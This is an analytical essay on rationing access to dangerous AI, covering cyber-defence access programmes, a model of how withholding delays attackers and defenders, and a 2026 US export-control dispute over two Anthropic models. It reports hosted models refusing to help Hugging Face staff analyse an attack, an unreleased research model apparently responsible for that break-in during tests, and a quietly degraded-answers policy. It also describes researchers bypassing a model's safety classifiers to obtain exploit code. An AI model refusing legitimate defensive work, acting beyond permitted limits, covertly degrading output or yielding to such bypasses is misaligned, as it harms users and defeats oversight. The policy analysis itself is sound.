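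Bostrom concludes that policing is needed by ruling out the alternatives. Threats of punishment do not stop people who are willing to die. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction regardless of the consequences. In a world of 8 billion, that ratio gives 8,000 people. If each of them tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99%, 80 would still succeed.

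Persuasion would not help much either. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers might reduce the risk by only 5% to 10%, because nobody knows how many it would take to devastate civilisation. The number could be anywhere from one to 100,000, a range of five tenfold steps. If the number is equally likely to fall in each step, halving the number of attackers covers only 0.3 of a step (log₁₀ 2), or 6% of the range.

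The remaining option is to stop each attacker before the attack. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI software checks the recordings for suspicious activity and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. International government would be needed because one country that refused to watch its citizens could become a base for attacks on all the others. It would also be needed if a new weapon gave states a strong incentive to strike first.

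Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could protect a dictatorship from revolt, and that a bad movement in control of a world government might never give up power. Governments could not safely wait for the danger to appear, because surveillance on this scale would take years to build and they might have only days of warning. They would have to build it in advance and keep it on standby, which he accepts would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism". The surveillance system would itself be hard to withdraw once it had spread, and the people who controlled it would be its most determined defenders.

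In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) takes the danger seriously but points to the history of the Stasi and the KGB, the East German and Soviet secret police. He asks whether designers could create "provably beneficial surveillance", with strong guarantees that it would both detect catastrophic threats and protect liberty. He is somewhat encouraged that Apple has rarely harmed individuals, although it knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most citizens. This is weak evidence, because Apple has competitors and no power to arrest anyone. Nielsen offers provably beneficial surveillance as a research direction and does not claim to have a design.

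It is also doubtful whether the system would work. Assembling a few household objects could take minutes and look harmless, so officers would have very little time to act. If they acted on weak evidence, they would detain many innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. International agreement may be harder still. He notes that the nuclear powers have feared annihilation for decades without agreeing to give up their weapons.

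The economist Robin Hanson questions whether small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing this trend. He also worries that extreme cases lead to bad general rules. The lack of such data is a good reason not to build mass surveillance because of a thought experiment, but it cannot rule out a sudden discovery, which would not show up in past data.

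Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures in the fields where such a discovery seems most likely. For example, governments could let only a few closely monitored companies make DNA and sell it as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. This would keep a chokepoint in place, but only if governments acted before the machines became common.

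## How institutions ration access, and whom rationing delays

Bostrom suggests having a few monitored companies supply synthetic DNA to everyone else. Most people could still get it, and a supplier could refuse a suspicious order. But a badly designed rationing rule can impose longer delays on people who would prevent harm than on those who would cause it.

### Six instruments

Governments and companies ration access in six main ways, and often combine several.

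| Instrument | Who decides | Information needed | How it leaks | What a refused person can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | The seller, or a government through a tax | What buyers will pay | Harmful users pay, or buyers resell | Find more money |
| Quota | The seller or a regulator | How much each user has already had | One user opens several accounts | Ask for a larger allowance |
| Licence | Usually a government | Whether the applicant meets set conditions | People act without a licence, or holders act for others | Often appeal to a court or tribunal |
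| Identity check | The seller or its contractor | Who the applicant is | Applicants use stolen or borrowed identities | Ask for a second check, if the seller allows one |
| Approval by purpose | The seller, sometimes with a government | What the applicant will do | Applicants lie, or change their plans later | Reapply with better evidence |
| Staged release | The developer | Who would do the most good with early access | Members share access, or thieves take it | Wait for the next stage |

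Institutions have rationed access by price, as with the American machine-gun tax, by quota, as with limits on cold medicine, and by licence, as with amateur radio. A seller who rations by price does not need to know who the buyers are, but cannot tell a hospital from a criminal gang with the same budget. Identity checks deter people who rely on anonymity, but a genuine passport is not evidence of good intentions. Approving applicants according to their purpose targets harm most directly, but it relies on information that malicious applicants have a strong reason to fake.

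Purpose is especially hard to judge in cybersecurity, because a defender testing a network and a criminal attacking it want much the same help from an AI model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out how the company relaxes its models' safeguards for people who do security work. Its rules, updated in October 2026, have three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply with a government identity document, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
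- **Red Team Access** covers authorised practice attacks. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users, and they need evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
- **Specialized Access** covers practice attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and sets no target time.

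Several of the rules are meant to prevent leaks. Organisations in the upper two tiers must attest that they run background checks and control their staff's devices. Anthropic stores most members' data to check for misuse. A security firm needs separate approval to serve clients, who usually receive the finished work without sending requests to the model themselves.

Applicants whom Anthropic refuses can reapply after seven days. Approved users can use a form to contest a blocked request, according to a letter Anthropic (2026) sent to one of them. But Anthropic decides both reapplications and appeals, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

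OpenAI's procedure has been harder to challenge. In *["Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success]*, a thread on the company's forum, a security researcher complained of being denied access after passing the identity check. A support agent replied that the process allowed no retries or appeals and that staff could not explain individual results. Anthropic had approved the same researcher immediately. One complaint does not show how often this happens, but legitimate applicants who are refused without a reason cannot tell what to correct.

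### Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic named only 12 of them, mainly American technology companies and banks.

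Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, based in over 15 countries and including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so members would have only a short head start.

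OpenAI's Daybreak programme accepts applications from individuals as well as organisations. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the external filters that screen requests to OpenAI's general models, and Daybreak Red offers models trained for security work. Members verify their identity, sign legal attestations and accept monitoring. Since September, individual members have also needed hardware security keys.

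The access tier makes a large difference. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0% of them. The general model completed 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access and 1.5% without it. Blue access alone therefore gives a defender little advantage over an ordinary customer for this kind of work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

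Both programmes have found many flaws, but users remain at risk until someone fixes the flaws and they install the fixes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. Patching was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

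The backlog has since grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from a company that sells data on software vulnerabilities, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, with 217 marked as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

These figures make Glasswing look worse than it was. The ledger grew out of Anthropic's scan of open-source projects, so it leaves out repairs that partners such as Mozilla made to their own code. It also seems to miss some open-source fixes, since VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. Not every finding needs urgent repair, either. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the software's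 maintainers gave only 51.3% of them those ratings. But even after a generous correction, thousands of flaws known to Anthropic remain unfixed.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reported that the company's Codex Security product had automatically judged more than 500,000 findings to be fixed and that, in a separate count, human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 as fixed. The two companies' totals are not comparable. OpenAI's look much better, but Codex Security mostly helps developers with their own code, which is easier than persuading strangers to repair theirs.

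Daybreak's newest model, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to a select group of Daybreak Red customers in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox. Mozilla soon began releasing fixes. The number of flaws found does not measure how many attacks early access prevented.

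### Commey's model

Defenders outside these programmes have to wait or find a substitute, and so do attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models what happens when the two groups find substitutes at different speeds.

Suppose a developer withholds a model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, might steal the weights, distil the hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or use a rival's release. Many defenders can use only the last of these. Commey gives each group a constant rate *λ* of finding an adequate substitute, so its average wait is 1/*λ* years. The chance that it has found one after *t* years is

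1 − *e*^(−*λt*).

Immediate release gives everyone access at once. It therefore adds something only for those who would still have been without a substitute. If the capability is worth *q* to a group, release adds an expected

*q* × *e*^(−*λt*)

to what that group has at time *t*. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. If the capability is equally useful to everyone and *q* is 1, the position after one year is as follows.

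| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Chance of having a substitute | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | Near 0 | Very long | Near 0% | Nearly 1 |

Opportunists are people who would misuse the model if it were easy to get but have no means of finding a substitute.

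Commey also adds up each group's access over all future years, giving less weight to later ones. With a discount rate *ρ*, a group's total under restriction is

*λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)).

A group's total discounted access rises with *λ*, the rate at which it finds a substitute, so restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more access than defenders exactly when the adversaries' rate is higher. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups 2.86, so restriction delays both but reduces the defenders' access more. These figures are averages, and at the baseline rates the defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

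### Why the model does not settle the policy

The harm opportunists could do is the main reason not to conclude that developers should release everything. Suppose that a unit of capability does as much good when defenders have it as it does harm when sophisticated adversaries have it. Release then has a net benefit of 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11 before counting opportunists, who gain almost a full unit. If opportunists do even 11% as much harm with that unit as sophisticated adversaries would, the benefit disappears. This calculation leaves out the everyday benefits of an open model, which favour release, and the fact that the weights cannot be recalled, which counts against it.

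The result also depends on the capability being about equally useful for attack and defence. At the baseline rates, adversaries gain more from release after one year if the capability is more than 1.28 (*e*^0.25) times as useful to them as to defenders. The result also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. In Commey's example, with rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders.

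Nobody has measured either rate, and Commey describes the baseline values as illustrative. Adversaries are plausibly faster, since they can break the law and defenders usually can't. But in the model, the two groups find substitutes independently. If a rival company publishes a comparable open-weight model, both groups can download it on the same day. If substitutes usually become available this way, the rates should be close, and any remaining gap would come from differences in hardware, skill and permission to use the open-weight model.

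Restrictions can slow defenders, as they did in July 2026 after an automated agent broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Staff asked commercial hosted models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. Commey suggests that providers could offer an emergency mode to responders they have already identified, with access limited to the case and a secure record of the responders' actions.

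Commey uses estimates of misuse, everyday benefits and permanent losses to compare four policies: hosted access only, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with few restrictions. Sophisticated users can strip safeguards from published weights, but they may still deter casual misuse.

At the baseline values, early access for defenders followed by publication after 1.72 years comes out slightly ahead. When Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values, publication with safeguards was best in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, hosted-only access in 18% and publication with few restrictions in 7%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. Hosted-only access was best in 32% of combinations with wider ranges and in 8% with narrower ones.

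The assumptions about everyday benefits matter at least as much as how quickly adversaries switch to substitutes. Commey assumes that open models bring much larger benefits than hosted ones, for example from privacy and competition. Hosted access was best in 31.5% of the combinations where this advantage was smallest and 6.5% of those where it was largest. The speed of adversaries made less difference, with hosted access best in 25.3% of combinations when they were slowest to switch and 12.9% when they were fastest. Someone who doubts the everyday benefits of open models could therefore accept Commey's point about delay and still favour restriction.

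### When a head start is worth having

A head start protects people only if the chosen defenders put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the model. If defenders deploy protection at a rate *μ*, adversaries find substitutes at a rate *λ* and publication comes after *τ* years, Commey's formula for the chance of success is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

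The table applies it to a one-year head start. The slower adversaries obtain a substitute at Commey's baseline rate, and the faster ones take six months on average. The six-month average is roughly in line with a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited by Commey, that leading open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A determined adversary may take more or less time, depending on its hardware, skills and other routes to a substitute.

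| Defenders' average time to deploy protection | Slower adversaries (*λ* = 0.95) | Faster adversaries (*λ* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 93% | 86% |
| 5 months (Commey's baseline) | 70% | 55% |
| 2 years | 26% | 18% |

A longer head start does not help the slowest defenders much. Even if the developer never published the model, defenders who need two years would beat the slower adversaries only 34% of the time. Helping these defenders work faster improves their odds much more.

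This supports the objection that a delay is wasted unless somebody uses it to make society more resilient. Glasswing's results suggest that large software companies with their own engineers used the time well, while many open-source projects lacked the staff to do so. OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative addresses this shortage by paying security researchers to check reports and prepare patches before either reaches maintainers. By June 2026, more than 30 open-source projects had agreed to take part, and dozens of patches had been merged through a first five-day sprint.

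Commey recommends tying a head start to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems rather than to a number of months. That seems right, although a developer cannot wait for every maintainer if rivals are about to release similar models. Outsiders also need a way to check progress. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic's reason is that describing unpatched flaws would help attackers, but it could publish how quickly partners fix the flaws without describing any of them.

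A delay can have some value even if nobody develops patches during it, because it keeps opportunists out while it lasts. That protection may be most of what restriction can offer where no good defence exists.

### The objection from concentrated power

Rationing gives power to whoever decides who gets access. Howard (2023) argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that no one can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, so a government that insists on safety will have to confine the public to a narrow service while the companies' staff keep the full model. If AI became extremely powerful, Howard argues, other people would try to steal the model or take over the organisations that control it. The board that licensed developers might also become the most powerful body in the world.

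Howard would regulate harmful uses and protect sensitive infrastructure. If criminals could use DNA printers to make a pathogen, for example, securing every printer would be hard, but easier than restricting all the world's computers. He also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful in itself, because a model only calculates numbers until somebody puts it to use. The Hugging Face incident makes it harder to separate development from use. OpenAI's investigation found that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the break-in, which happened during the company's internal tests.

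In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but he objects to a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who can do research. His best example is an Anthropic policy that could quietly make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism. Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded publicly and privately, with enough computing power for independent scientists to work on the most advanced models.

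A commons would give researchers an alternative to joining a private company. It would still need rules about who could use its most dangerous models, so the power to refuse people would be spread more widely but would still exist.

Commey's account of companies' incentives partly supports both critics. Hosted access protects a company's subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer, so the company may restrict more than is good for society. But a company can also publish too much, for instance to undercut a competitor, while other people are harmed by the misuse.

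The danger of concentrated power is a strong reason not to let the company that profits from refusals make the final decision on them. Published criteria, written reasons and an independent appeal would all help. The same danger is a weaker reason to publish a dangerous model's weights, because publication, unlike a bad access rule, cannot be reversed. Howard would reply that a company or licensing board might become too powerful for anyone to change its rules. That risk grows with the number of important activities that depend on the same few models.

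### Who is left out

Leicht expects the US government and trusted American firms to get the newest models first, and thinks security agencies could hold a model back for their own use. Access would then widen to companies that passed strict checks. Small start-ups and foreign governments might get only finished products such as chatbots, with usage limits. By the time everyone had unrestricted access, the next model would already be going through the same stages.

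Early access to Mythos largely fitted this forecast. In May 2026 a Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no direct access to the model, and warned against assuming that it would always get new models early, ORF Middle East reports. Access has since widened. By October, individual researchers anywhere in the world could apply to use newer Mythos models for defensive work if they had a paid Anthropic plan. OpenAI has agreed partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union institutions. Most of these partners are rich countries, so the partnerships do little to address the objection that rationing leaves poorer countries behind.

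OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services in the United States and abroad. This could help organisations that have no money for security, but OpenAI chooses whom to help and can end the subsidy.

Small firms face a different obstacle, because evidence of trustworthiness takes time and money to acquire. A small security-testing firm without a recognised industry credential can still apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs two certified testers. A new firm cannot meet the registration requirement, even if its founders are honest.

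Leicht suggests that foreign governments offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access. A company that broke the agreement would lose power to an expensive data centre. Forethought adds that countries could buy shares in AI companies, or use so much AI that cutting them off would be costly. These strategies suit countries with money or spare energy. The poorest countries would probably still depend on subsidies, open-weight models or an international body that bought access for them.

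### Safety or scarcity

Companies also ration access because they do not have enough chips. Leicht treats this shortage as separate from security concerns and from the US government's wish to use access as a bargaining tool. A customer who is refused access may find it hard to tell which of the three was the reason.

A shortage of compute and a risk of misuse call for different rules. A company short of compute needs to limit total use, which it can do by raising prices or setting quotas, without checking what anyone is doing. A company worried about misuse needs to refuse particular people and purposes, even if the request is for a single answer and its chips are idle. Extra data centres would relieve a shortage without making dangerous requests any safer, though better defences might justify wider access.

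One way to tell whether a company is restricting access because of scarcity or safety is to ask what would end the restriction. If a higher payment or new capacity would end it, the cause is probably scarcity. If the company would lift it only after testing new safeguards or checking the applicant, the cause is more likely to be safety. The test is imperfect because a company may have both reasons, and it has an incentive to call a shortage a safety measure, which sounds more responsible.

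The two kinds of rationing can also work against each other. High prices for the newest models keep out some opportunists, but also underfunded hospitals and volunteer maintainers, while a well-funded criminal group can pay. In Commey's terms, scarcity can lower defenders' rate of access more than adversaries'. A company that rations mainly for safety should therefore reserve some computing power for approved defenders who cannot afford the market price.

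## Hosted and published AI models in 2026

Companies usually decide who can use their hosted models. In June 2026 the US government intervened, and within hours nobody outside Anthropic could use two of the world's most capable models.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, while Fable 5 was for the general public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked Fable 5's conversations and blocked requests that might help an attacker. Anthropic made them strict enough to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

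Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, bypassed some of these safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, says the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and the company's.

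On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to identify foreign nationals. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that customers registered with an email address and never had to state their nationality. Software that disguises a user's location is cheap, and location would not have identified a foreign engineer working in San Francisco. Anthropic therefore shut down both models for everyone.

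Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable stayed offline, although it had stronger safeguards. Officials could vet the organisations on the list but not the public.

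Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused ordinary programming requests more often. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its other partners, including those abroad.

The US lifted its restrictions on the models on the condition that Anthropic look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to its most advanced new models and their safeguards, along with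 staff and computing power for joint research.

### Whether the bypass justified the order

Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable and described the order as a reluctant last resort. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem. The administration also feared that military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would misuse the models.

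On the day of the order, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws as Fable. It also tested eight other models on the exploit, and all of them could write the same demonstration. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that the American order to Anthropic did not restrict.

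Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and formerly Facebook's chief security officer, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those publicly available models already posed. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports Stamos's view that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. More than 100 security researchers also objected that the order was hindering defensive work, according to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

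The public evidence on this bypass favours Anthropic, but the government's broader worry is harder to dismiss. Fable has all the underlying abilities of Mythos, and only the safeguards keep the public from using them. Anthropic thinks that someone will probably find a "universal jailbreak" eventually, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour at once. Nobody had found one for Fable by the end of June. A government could reasonably want the power to act quickly if somebody did, but that doesn't justify using the same power against a minor failure. Anthropic warned that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every bypass.

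Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Commerce reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. But two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, which is some evidence that Anthropic was not the only target.

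Anthropic did not object to government control in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the dispute, the company began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how severe a bypass is. The draft scale would measure how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily other people could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure. Such a scale would give officials a threshold for acting, but the companies drafting it have an interest in low scores, so somebody else should probably assign them.

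### Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. The letter was also the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig.

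Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a mismatch between the legal authority the letter cited and the people it covered. One cited rule concerns military-intelligence users from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

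Lawyers mainly disagree about whether a customer who sends a question to a hosted model and receives an answer has received any controlled technology. American rules treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign employee a model's weights would probably count as a release. But customers of a hosted model never see the weights, and the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It had also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release.

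The government could reply that customers can extract some of a model's ability by distillation. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing models to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States still doesn't count as an export under the rules. If the possibility of difficult reconstruction doesn't make sharing a program a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should do so for a model.

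Rozenshtein considers another theory, that some of the answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed for a cyberattack. This would justify blocking those answers, but to block every answer the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, a factual point the two sides disputed. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. The House would have had little reason to pass it if existing law clearly covered such use.

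Rozenshtein calls the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. No court ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### A quick shutdown and a short ban

The shutdown clearly showed that a company can technically withdraw and restore access to models it hosts. Anthropic removed both models within hours of the letter, and restoring access took little more than turning the service back on.

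The episode is much weaker evidence of political staying power, because the controls lasted only 18 days. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry, so both sides wanted a quick settlement. Still, the government did not simply give in to commercial pressure. Officials had told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their concerns, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, and they obtained several commitments in return.

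The case was also an easy one because customers had used Fable for only three days and could fall back on Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover. A government that withdrew a model after a year would face opposition from hospitals, banks and software companies that had built it into their work. But it might also have much better evidence of harm, and then the public might tolerate a longer ban. We can't tell from eighteen days in June 2026 which of these would matter more.

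Cutting off access to AI may also weaken America's power to do so again. Some European lawmakers called that power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. India's response to nuclear controls suggests that a country with enough money and scientists may eventually build its own. Open-weight models are a quicker alternative, since a government can run them on its own computers without training anything.

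### Government selection of customers

The export controls ended in June, but the government kept a role in deciding who got new models. A 2 June executive order had invited developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The arrangement was voluntary and gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

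On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said this arrangement should not become the long-term default and that it expected a wider release within weeks. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that appointees were choosing the customers with "No law. No process. No oversight."

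In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was deciding which organisations could use the latest models, citing two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made these choices themselves, according to a reprint of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the arrangement covered the partner lists for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak and ran through a programme called Gold Eagle.

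The White House replied that participation was voluntary and that it did not approve private companies' releases. That may be formally correct, but if Sacks's account is right, Anthropic turned down a request in June and received an export order soon afterwards. Any company that remembered this would think carefully before refusing another request.

The administration finished its framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the largest developers had read the framework, that open-source developers mostly had not received a preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right called for its release. The conditions for companies to get early access as "trusted partners"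 were also unclear, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

It may be sensible to keep the details of a test secret if developers could otherwise train a model to pass it. Keeping the rules on who may be a customer secret is much harder to defend, because applicants need to know what they have to show. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued for verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions.

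By early December 2026, Congress had not given the government a clear power to block a dangerous model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that would grant this power, including a revised bill from Trahan. Without such a law, the government's influence depends on voluntary cooperation and the possibility of another export letter.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Until then, it could still have decided not to publish them. Afterwards, it could close its own service and ask websites to remove the files, but it could not do what Anthropic had done in June.

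Having the file is very different from being able to use it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. The space they need is

number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 bytes.

In the common 16-bit format, K3's parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes. Compressing them to 4 bits each would cut this to 1.4 terabytes, small enough for a portable drive. But a computer needs to hold the parameters in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold about 1% of the compressed version. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could hold all of it, with little room left for the text the model was working on.

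Publication gave K3 to companies, universities, governments and well-funded criminals much more than to ordinary people at home, who mostly lack the hardware to run it. Someone without the hardware can pay a company to run the model, which makes them a customer of a hosted service again. But many companies can host the same published model, so if one refuses a customer, that person can try another. Because storage is cheap, people who cannot afford to run K3 now can also keep a copy until the hardware costs less.

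### What the open-weight lag means for hosted models

Open-weight models generally trail frontier models by several months, and those small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip trail by up to a year. For cyber abilities, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months.

The lag limits how long a control on a hosted model can keep an ability from people who are willing to switch to open-weight models. If open-weight models catch up *L* months after a hosted model's launch and a government withdraws the hosted model after *s* months, these people lose the ability for at most *L* − *s* months. Waiting for evidence of harm shortens that period, which is Collingridge's dilemma on a scale of months. With a lag of four to seven months, a government that acts immediately delays these users by at most four to seven months. Waiting three months reduces the delay to between one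 and four months, and waiting eight months eliminates it.

Fable 5 appeared on 9 June, so if the lag stays the same, an open-weight model with its cyber abilities would appear between early October 2026 and early January 2027. This estimate is rough, because the lag is an average and Fable may have been unusually far ahead. By the day of the order, the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 already had the abilities that the Amazon bypass exposed.

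Safeguards shorten the lag further for malicious users. An attacker who asks Fable for help with a cyberattack usually gets a refusal or an answer from an older model, whereas sophisticated users can strip the safeguards from published weights. An open-weight model may therefore become the attacker's best option well before it matches Fable's full capabilities. But Fable will help ordinary customers with nearly everything they want, so if they lost access, they would have to use a weaker model for months.

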